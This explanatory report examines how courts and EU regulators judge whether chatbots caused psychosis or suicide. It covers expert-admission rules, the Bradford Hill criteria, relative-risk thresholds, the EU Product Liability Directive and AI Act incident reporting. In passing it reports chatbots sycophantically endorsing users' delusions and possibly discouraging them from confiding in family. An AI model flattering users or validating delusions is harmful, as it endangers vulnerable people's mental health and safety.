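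In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta and YouTube appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026; *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). A higher court could reverse the verdict on a point of law, such as the reach of Section 230, without deciding whether the features were harmful.

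### How judges screen experts

A judge can check whether an expert's reasoning is sound enough for a jury to hear. Federal judges follow *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the US Supreme Court told them to consider, for example, whether anyone has tested the expert's theory, how often the method gives wrong answers and how widely other scientists accept it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the Supreme Court tightened in 2023, requires the side offering an expert to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable.

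California's test for admitting expert opinions comes from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A judge should exclude an opinion if it is speculative, rests on material that experts can't reasonably rely on, or isn't supported by the material the expert used. But the judge may not choose between competing experts or settle scientific controversies.

Kuhl applied this test to the plaintiffs' experts in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025). Her ruling compares two earlier California cases:

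- In *Onglyza Product Cases* (2023), an expert claimed that a diabetes drug could cause heart failure. He relied on one trial, whose authors had warned that the finding might be due to chance, and did not consider other human studies that had found no link. The court excluded him.
- In *Garner v. BNSF Railway* (2024), experts blamed a railway worker's lymphoma on diesel exhaust, though no study had reached that conclusion. The appeals court said they should have been allowed to testify, partly because the first victims of a new hazard would otherwise lose before scientists had time to study it.

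A chatbot expert who relied only on the exploratory finding about social satisfaction in the three-week sycophancy trial would resemble the expert in *Onglyza*. An expert who combined trials, chat logs and clinical records, and explained the weaknesses of each, would have a better chance under *Garner*.

Kuhl allowed ten of the eleven experts to testify, though not about the companies' intentions, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*. The companies had objected that the experts could not separate the effects of features from those of content. Bagot could not name a study that had shown people the same content with different features. Kuhl replied that studies that found harm regardless of what people viewed tended to implicate the features that platforms share.

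This argument may be enough to let an expert testify, but it is scientifically weak. A study that doesn't record content doesn't hold it constant, so harmful posts could still explain the result. Chatbot researchers can do better by giving the same model different instructions and randomly assigning people to each version. The distinction between design and content may also matter less for chatbots, since the company's own model writes the replies.

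The companies also objected that another expert, the scientist Gary Goldfield, had looked for harms without weighing benefits. Kuhl rejected this too. An expert on general causation has to show only that a product can cause harm, and a product can do so even if it helps more people than it hurts. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the product would need evidence of both harms and benefits.

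### Rulings in the federal cases

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers oversees similar federal lawsuits in California. In one, a school district in Breathitt County, Kentucky, sought the cost of dealing with students' compulsive use of social media. She refused to end the case before trial in *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, February 2026). Under Kentucky law, the companies' conduct had to be a substantial factor in the harm, but it did not have to be the only cause or even the main one. Jurors could rely on circumstantial evidence if it showed that the conduct was a probable cause of the harm and not just a possible one.

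The district's evidence included a 2021 survey in which 19 percent of its sixth graders said they checked social media every couple of minutes. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that a jury could infer that children under 13 would not have used the platforms if the companies had enforced their age limits properly. That inference depends on how well the limits would have worked. Young users of Character.AI, for example, easily evaded its age limits.

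In March, she also excluded three opinions by two of the companies' experts, which prevented the companies from presenting expert testimony that social media isn't harmful to children, according to Daily Journal's *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial* (2026). Snap, YouTube and TikTok settled the case in May, as Hughes reports in *Legal Challenges Continue Against Social Media Companies*.

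In another case, 29 states accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers of its platforms and of using harmful designs. Meta had denied that its platforms were addictive, and it argued that these denials could not be false because the main psychiatric manuals don't list social media addiction as a disorder. In June 2026, Gonzalez Rogers found a genuine factual dispute over whether such addiction exists and what it involves, meaning only that a reasonable jury could decide either way (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

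She planned to have an eight-member jury advise her in August. The states proposed $1.4 trillion in penalties and Meta proposed $4 million, according to Law360's case timeline, *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction*. Meta settled with the states that month without resolving any causal question. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or to avoid legal costs, bad publicity or a small chance of an enormous penalty.

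Other federal judges have been stricter about expert testimony. Faegre Drinker's *Plaintiffs’ Second Bite at the General Causation Apple* (2024) describes lawsuits claiming that acetaminophen (Tylenol) taken during pregnancy causes autism or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A New York judge excluded all five of the plaintiffs' original experts on general causation, which ended about 550 cases. In March 2026, a judge in Gonzalez Rogers's own district excluded the experts in more than 100 cases that blamed metals in baby food for the same two conditions, according to Winston & Strawn's *A Recipe for Exclusion* (2026).

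Hollingsworth LLP's *The Social Media MDL Shows Why Rule 702 Must Be Properly Enforced* (2026), by lawyers who advise defendants, argues that Gonzalez Rogers should have been equally strict. In their view, she let the jury decide questions about reliability that the 2023 amendment assigns to judges. The Raines' lawsuit and those coordinated with it are in California state court, where *Sargon* applies, but the suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate is in federal court. Two families with the same expert could therefore get different rulings.

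### Bradford Hill's viewpoints applied to chatbots

An expert on general causation has to explain why an association is likely to be causal. Many experts, including Goldfield, use nine viewpoints that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. Hill did not intend them as a checklist, and only temporality, the requirement that a cause precede its effect, is logically necessary. The table applies all nine to chatbots.

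| Viewpoint | Delusions | Suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Strength: is the association large? | Unknown, because no known study compares new psychosis in users and similar non-users | Unknown, for lack of a similar comparison |
| Consistency: do different studies agree? | Danish and Tennessee records, users' accounts and chat logs describe similar cases, but none gives a rate among users | Families blame chatbots for deaths, while 30 of 1,006 Replika users said it had stopped an attempt |
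| Specificity: is the harm particular to this exposure? | No, psychosis has many other causes | No, suicide has many other causes |
| Temporality: did the exposure come first? | Often unclear, because early symptoms can lead to heavy use | Use comes before the death, but suicidal thoughts may come before the use |
| Gradient: does more exposure bring more harm? | Harmed users' logs are very long, but there are no comparable logs from unharmed users | No direct data; heavier users in the MIT and OpenAI trial had worse social outcomes, but they chose how much to talk |
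| Plausibility: is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, chatbots repeatedly endorsed users' delusions | Yes, in both directions: a chatbot can discourage users from confiding in family or encourage them to seek help |
| Coherence: does the claim fit other knowledge? | Fairly well, since lost sleep can worsen psychosis and some users talk to chatbots all night | It is compatible with national death counts, but those could hide a large effect in either direction |
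| Experiment: does changing the exposure change the harm? | Safer replies made later replies slightly safer, but only in tests with simulated users | Trials have been far too small to measure deaths |
| Analogy: do similar exposures cause similar harm? | People sometimes adopt the delusions of someone close to them | One model linked searches for websites promoting suicide to adult deaths, but a second model of the same data did not |

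The evidence is strongest that chatbots can worsen delusions in people who are already ill. Clinicians in two countries have described this, and the chat logs show how it could happen. The evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people is much weaker. Chatbots could plausibly contribute to some suicides, but an expert could use much the same evidence to argue that they prevent suicides.

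Courts disagree about whether an expert may analyze several harms together. The judge in the Tylenol cases criticized experts for combining autism, ADHD and other conditions. Kuhl let Goldfield combine a range of mental harms because the plaintiffs before her alleged a range. In chatbot cases it would be better to analyze each harm separately, because a finding that chatbots reinforce delusions is weak evidence about whether they contribute to suicide in people without delusions.

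An expert also has to account for confounding. According to Winston & Strawn's *Trio of Tylenol Product Liability Opinions Exemplifies Effective Judicial Gatekeeping*, the Tylenol judge excluded a later Bradford Hill analysis because it did not fairly address the possibility that genes explained the link. For chatbots, the obvious confounder is earlier mental illness. An analysis that found more suicides among heavy users but didn't account for their psychiatric histories should also be excluded.

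### When the risk more than doubles

Evidence that an exposure can cause a harm (general causation) doesn't show that it harmed a particular plaintiff. Some courts conclude that it more likely than not did if the relative risk (RR) is above 2, because the attributable fraction, (RR − 1) / RR, is then more than half, and the probability of causation is at least that large.

Such a relative risk is sufficient if the study is free of confounding and other bias, chance doesn't explain the result, and the plaintiff resembles the people in the study. The last condition can easily fail. Suppose that 10 percent of users talk to a chatbot all night and have 21 times their usual risk of a crisis, while it has no effect on anyone else. If both groups start with the same risk, the average relative risk is

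0.10 × 21 + 0.90 × 1 = 3

A light user who had a crisis could cite a relative risk of 3, although the chatbot had no effect on light users.

Chance is a serious problem in studies of rare harms. If 120 in every million non-users die by suicide in a year and the true relative risk for users is 2.5, a study would need about 900,000 users and 900,000 non-users for the lower end of its 95 percent interval to reach the threshold of 2.0. It would record roughly 270 deaths among users and 108 among non-users, and the interval would run from 2.0 to 3.1.

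But an exposure can cause harm without a relative risk above 2. If it only makes deaths happen sooner, the relative risk may not rise at all, and the deaths it prevents can mask those it causes. A plaintiff may also have personal evidence, such as a chat log, that raises the probability of causation in their case above the group average.

Courts have treated the rule differently. When *Daubert* returned to a federal appeals court in 1995, the court held that California law required the plaintiffs to show that a morning-sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects. The Texas Supreme Court also relied on doubling in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), though it said a relative risk above 2 was not a litmus test. In *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer, New Jersey's highest court treated a relative risk above 2 as one piece of evidence and let experts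 also consider the individual patient.

*Garner* is hard to reconcile with a strict doubling rule. One expert in the case estimated that the worker's exposure would cause 2,864 to 3,875 extra cancers of all kinds per million people. About 20,000 per million Americans develop non-Hodgkin's lymphoma during their lives. Even if every extra cancer were a lymphoma, and the estimate covered a whole lifetime, the risk would rise by only about a fifth. The appeals court still held that the expert could tell a jury that diesel exhaust had probably contributed to the worker's lymphoma.

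The rule works best as a starting point. A well-conducted study that found a relative risk of 4 would give a plaintiff suing over a chatbot a strong case, unless the plaintiff differed from the study's participants in some important way. If the study found a relative risk of 1.2, the plaintiff would need persuasive individual evidence, but a judge who dismissed the case on that number alone would be misreading it.

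### What jurors can infer

Critics of these trials worry that jurors will infer causation from a company's embarrassing documents and a plaintiff's suffering. In the states' case, the evidence included an employee's message that "IG [Instagram] is a drug" and an internal presentation that found addiction was common on the platform. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said yes when asked in a deposition whether the company knew that problematic use was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

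Such documents are good evidence that people at Meta knew of a possible danger, which matters for negligence and failure to warn. They are weaker evidence that Instagram caused anyone's depression, because employees can be wrong about that. Jurors who are angry that a company ignored a warning may not consider the two questions separately.

If a company randomly gave some users a feature and then measured their distress, its internal data could be better evidence than any published study. OpenAI ran an A/B test before releasing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, though the test mainly showed that users liked the update. Lawyers in chatbot cases should ask for the results of internal experiments as well as emails, and companies should be able to use favorable results in their defense.

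The plaintiff's own story presents a different problem, because jurors see someone who used a product heavily and became ill, but not the many heavy users who stayed well. Before the Los Angeles trial, a lawyer for Meta argued that only an expert could identify the medical cause of an injury, Bloomberg Government reports. Kuhl asked why the rule should depend on whether a distressed person had seen a doctor. Jurors in California can award damages for emotional distress without hearing an expert, for example to someone who became miserable after being unfairly fired. Most people understand that kind of distress from experience, but they have much less basis for judging whether a chatbot triggered a first psychotic episode.

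The best reply to the critics is that a civil jury, unlike scientists, can't wait for a better study. It has to decide with the evidence available, and it can also be wrong when it declines to find causation. Suppose that in each of 100 cases, there is a 60 percent chance that the product caused the harm. Jurors who found for every plaintiff would be wrong about 40 times, while jurors who demanded near certainty would find for every company and be wrong about 60 times.

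This reply doesn't justify choosing whichever story sounds best. If the chance that a chatbot contributed to a death is 40 percent, the family should lose, even if no other single explanation seems as likely. The calculation also works only if jurors can estimate these probabilities reasonably well, which the critics doubt.

Judges can help jurors by letting them hear about other possible causes of the harm. Before the second Los Angeles trial, Kuhl let the companies introduce evidence of such causes, including sexual assault, according to Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026). Such evidence can be painful for plaintiffs, but without it jurors can't properly judge what would have happened otherwise. Judges could also ask jurors a more specific question than whether a company's negligence was a substantial factor. In a chatbot case, they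 could ask whether the safer design that the plaintiff proposes would probably have prevented the harm.

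## European Union rules on liability and incident reports

Plaintiffs in the American cases have to prove causation, and often only the company has the documents they need. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets courts presume a causal link in some circumstances. The EU's AI Act requires some developers to report serious incidents before anyone has proved what caused them.

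### What the directive covers

The directive makes even a careful manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defective product. It covers products marketed after December 8, 2026. The original text said December 9, which the EU corrected in May. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software as a product, whether or not people pay for it. Its preamble includes software used over the internet and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. OpenAI's argument in California that ChatGPT is a service would therefore be much weaker in Europe.

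The preamble excludes "information", such as the content of an e-book, so a chatbot company could still argue that it isn't liable for its chatbot's replies. In *Krone* (2021), a reader was injured after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The company could compare its chatbot's replies to that column. An injured user could answer that the replies are what the software does when it runs, and that under the preamble, manufacturers are responsible for products designed to develop unexpected behavior. Courts have not yet decided which reading is right.

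Many chatbots were on the market before December 2026. A later update that counts as a "substantial modification" can bring one of them under the new rules. This generally means an unforeseen change in what the product does that also changes or increases the danger. A more sycophantic version might qualify. A family could therefore have to show that an update made the chatbot more dangerous before they could use the rules that make proof easier.

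The directive covers death, physical injury and "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to the preamble, a doctor must have certified the psychological damage, and it must affect the person's general state of health. A psychotic episode would qualify, but the small drop in social satisfaction in the three-week sycophancy trial would not.

### An invented claim

Suppose a new chatbot goes on sale in Germany in February 2027. A teacher who has had depression talks to it most nights for six weeks, and it repeatedly agrees that her neighbors are sending her coded messages. A hospital then diagnoses her with psychosis, and she sues the manufacturer. She has to prove damage, a defect, and a causal link between the two. Her hospital records prove the damage.

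**Disclosure.** Under Article 9, she must first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the chat log and a letter from the hospital. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, for example tests of how often the chatbot endorsed delusions. The company may have to compile new documents, such as a count of similar complaints. The court must keep disclosure proportionate and protect trade secrets. The company can also ask for her evidence, which might include medical records and conversations with other chatbots.

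A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would not make an otherwise defective product safe. But the teacher can't prove a defect just by showing that the next version endorses fewer delusions, because a better product does not by itself make an earlier one defective.

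Under Article 10, the court presumes a defect in any of these situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence the court ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in ordinary use.

A chatbot that fluently agrees with a delusion is not obviously malfunctioning, so the teacher would probably have to rely on one of the other two or prove the defect with test results.

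The test for a causal link compares the defective chatbot with the same chatbot without the defect, so the claimant does not have to show that she would have stayed well with no chatbot. Once she has established the defect, the court presumes that it caused her psychosis if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect". Judges are to assess this fit mainly from similar cases, so she could cite the Danish and Tennessee patient records and the logs of delusional conversations.

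Using similar cases this way is risky because none of those studies shows how many people received similar replies and stayed well. A court that looked only at harmed users could conclude that psychosis is typical of a defect, even if the defect rarely causes it.

If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, for instance because of technical complexity, the teacher has to show only that the defect is a likely cause. She would not have to explain how the chatbot works internally or prove that the difficulty exists.

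The directive does not give a percentage for "likely". If the word means more than 50 percent, the presumption would help most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability. It would change little in Ireland, where civil courts already decide on the balance of probabilities. If the evidence made it 60 percent likely that the defect caused the teacher's illness, she could lose under a stricter national standard but win with the presumption.

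The company can rebut any of these presumptions. For example, messages to a friend might show that she was certain about the neighbors before she first used the chatbot. The company could also replay her conversation with a more skeptical version of the chatbot, though the replay could not show whether she would have believed that version's replies.

If the defect was one cause of the harm, the company can't reduce its liability by blaming other people, such as relatives, for failing to step in. A court may reduce that liability if the injured person was also at fault. In a European case like *Raine*, OpenAI might therefore benefit from arguing that Raine had ignored warnings, but the court would have to decide whether a suicidal 16-year-old was at fault in any meaningful sense.

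The company also has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. This covers not only the knowledge available at launch but also any that emerges while the company still controls the product, for example through updates. A chatbot maker could therefore have trouble using this defense if studies revealed the problem after launch, while it was still running the service.

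### Which countries have enacted it

A directive takes effect through national laws, and an injured person generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. The 27 member states have until December 9, 2026, to pass those laws. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other states had drafts. It found no known public progress in Spain, Portugal, Greece, Luxembourg or Malta.

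Germany has since become at least the fourth. Its parliament passed the law on October 8, and the government published it on October 27, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Austria had consulted on a draft, but its government had not submitted a bill to parliament by December 4. A limited search found no complete count newer than Reed Smith's.

The national laws may also differ. Reed Smith reports that the Finnish and Swedish proposals word the "excessive difficulties" test less strictly, which might make the presumption easier to obtain in those countries than in Germany. The directive does not expressly allow this variation, so courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

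### What counts as a serious incident

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" harms such as death, serious harm to health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), serious harm to health includes a condition that requires hospitalization and a psychological disease that impairs daily functioning.

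One of the guidance's examples of indirect harm is a system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. By the same reasoning, a chatbot could indirectly cause a relapse by persuading a patient to stop taking medicine. The guidance would exclude harm from uses that the provider did not intend and could not reasonably foresee.

Under the guidance's counterfactual test, an incident caused a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without the incident. Like the test in the AI Incident Database, this could cover a death that would have happened later without the chatbot.

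*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act (2024), which covers high-risk systems, requires providers to report a harm once they establish a causal link to their system or the "reasonable likelihood" of such a link. The article does not define "reasonable likelihood" as a percentage, but the draft guidance suggests it may mean that the harm would probably not have occurred without the system.

The choice of threshold could decide whether regulators hear about a widespread harm. In the earlier example, 150 of a million users die by suicide, and 120 of them would have died without the chatbot. If the chatbot prevents no deaths and the company knows nothing else about these users, there is a 20 percent chance that the chatbot caused any given death. A company that reported only deaths with a probability above 50 percent would report none, although its chatbot had caused 30. With a threshold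 of 10 percent, it would report all 150, including the 120 that would have happened anyway. Regulators would learn more from the total number of suicides among users and comparable non-users than from reports under either threshold.

The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough to require a report. The table compares the main deadlines, which run from when the company becomes aware of the incident.

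| Type of harm | High-risk systems | General-purpose models, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are maximums, and the provider of a high-risk system may send an incomplete report first. Under the code, a developer sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. However, a short deadline has little effect if the company never learns of the death.

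### Which reporting duties apply now

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed much of the European Union's AI Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), obligations for high-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring and credit scoring, now begin on December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they begin on August 2, 2028.

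It is less clear whether the changes formally postponed Article 73, which is in a different chapter from the main requirements for high-risk systems. But the article applies only to providers of high-risk systems, so it should have little practical effect until the rest of the high-risk rules begin. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the postponement.

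The reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk has applied since August 2025, and the July changes did not postpone it. Developers of models that were on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The developer of a recent leading model must therefore report a death if it reasonably suspects that the model contributed. A small company that builds a companion app on someone else's model may be the first to hear from the family, but it generally has no such duty.

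The postponement also affects lawsuits under the Product Liability Directive, which lets a court presume a defect when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks a system for keeping required logs. Claimants can't rely on the AI Act's high-risk rules for this presumption until those rules apply.

### American rules that need less proof

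The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 may need less proof of causation than a bereaved family that sues. In a typical deception case, a state has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead consumers about something important to them. If a company advertised that its safeguards reliably detect users in crisis but found frequent failures in its own tests, a state could win without identifying anyone who died. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

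Judging some safety claims requires evidence of causation. When states accused Meta of falsely denying that its platforms were addictive, the judge had to consider whether social media addiction exists. That was a question of general causation, which the states could address without proving what had made each teenager ill. A deception case also gives a company no reason to improve its product if it can stop making safety claims instead.

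California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, imposes duties that apply before anyone has been harmed. Operators must have a published procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. These counts will be as hard to interpret as OpenAI's weekly figures, because a service with few referrals may have few users in crisis or may fail to detect most of them.

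People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue to recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They still have to connect the violation to an injury, but the minimum award means they do not have to prove how large the loss was.

### Why different decisions need different evidence

How sure we should be before acting depends on what happens if we are wrong. Let p be the probability that a product is causing harm, L the loss from failing to act if it is, and C the loss from acting if it isn't. Acting has the lower expected loss when

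p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

The table applies this rule to five decisions, with invented losses. The units differ between rows, so only the ratio within each row matters.

| Decision | Loss from a false alarm (C) | Loss from failing to act (L) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report an incident | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Restore the previous version for six months | 25 deaths | 150 deaths | 14% |
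| Withdraw the chatbot for six months | 100 deaths | 150 deaths | 40% |
| Compensate a family | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Punish the company | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Reports take some staff time, but they can reveal a pattern that no single company or doctor would see. The European Commission says one aim of the reporting duty is to detect risks early (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). A very low reporting threshold can defeat this purpose if thousands of weak reports hide a few important ones. Companies may also report less if the public treats each report as an admission of fault.

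For the second and third rows, suppose that a new version of a chatbot has 10 million users. Early data suggest that it causes 30 more deaths per million users a year than either the previous version or no chatbot. Better data will show in six months whether this is true. If it is, waiting for those data will result in 30 × 10 × 0.5 = 150 additional deaths.

Acting on a false alarm can also cause deaths. Suppose the alarm is false, and the new version prevents 5 deaths per million users a year compared with the previous version, and 20 compared with no chatbot. With 10 million users, restoring the previous version for six months would lead to 25 more deaths, and withdrawing the chatbot would lead to 100 more. If there is a 30 percent chance that the alarm is real, the company should restore the previous version but not withdraw the chatbot. A company can restore a previous version quickly,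 as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it reversed its sycophantic update. If the chatbot had no benefits, even a small chance of serious harm would justify withdrawing it.

Changing a system quickly after an incident can make it harder to learn what went wrong. Article 73 partly addresses this by requiring providers investigating a high-risk system to inform the authority before altering it in ways that might affect later evaluation of the causes. A chatbot company could save a working copy of the suspect version before replacing it.

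Awarding compensation requires stronger evidence than filing an incident report because someone has to pay it. Making a company pay for a death it did not cause is about as bad as denying the same sum to a family whose relative the chatbot did harm. If the two errors count equally, the threshold is a 50 percent probability that the chatbot caused the harm, which is the usual American standard for civil cases.

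Wrongly punishing a company is a more serious error than wrongly making it pay compensation, because punishment also assigns blame. California juries can award punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. This standard applies to the company's conduct, so a company that hid alarming test results may deserve a penalty even if nobody can determine how many people its product harmed. A company that caused a death it could not have foreseen may owe compensation but deserve no punishment.

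### The objection from companies with vulnerable users

The Federation of German Industries (BDI, 2026) argues that the directive's disclosure duties and looser proof requirements put industry at a disadvantage and could encourage abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly and give trade secrets more protection.

Chatbot makers could also argue that presumptions penalize products used by people already at risk. Suppose a mental health chatbot has 100,000 users, 140 of whom would die by suicide in a year without it. The chatbot prevents 35 of those deaths and causes 7 others, so 112 users die. If courts presumed that the chatbot caused 20 of the 112 deaths, the company would pay for almost three times as many deaths as the chatbot caused and get no credit for the 35 it prevented. The company might then turn away people with depression. If those people found no equally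 good help, 28 more would die each year.

One argument for the presumptions is that companies hold the evidence. The directive's preamble justifies them partly by saying that manufacturers have expert knowledge and are better informed than the people they injure. A court also can't presume causation merely because a user has died. The claimant has to prove a defect or, if proof is excessively difficult, show that any unproven element (the defect, the causal link or both) is likely.

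This argument is convincing about what the chatbot did, because the company has the model, the test results and often the logs, but less so about what the user would have done if the chatbot had replied differently, which neither side can observe. On that question, a presumption mainly decides who pays when nobody knows the answer. Even so, one argument for making the company pay is that it can insure itself and spread the cost over all its users, while a family can't.

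But companies can find out what happened to similar users who received similar replies, which families almost never can. Courts should ask for this comparison before deciding that a harm is typical of a defect. It would give a company whose chatbot helps vulnerable people a fair way to rebut the presumption, and make it harder for a company to blame every death on earlier illness.
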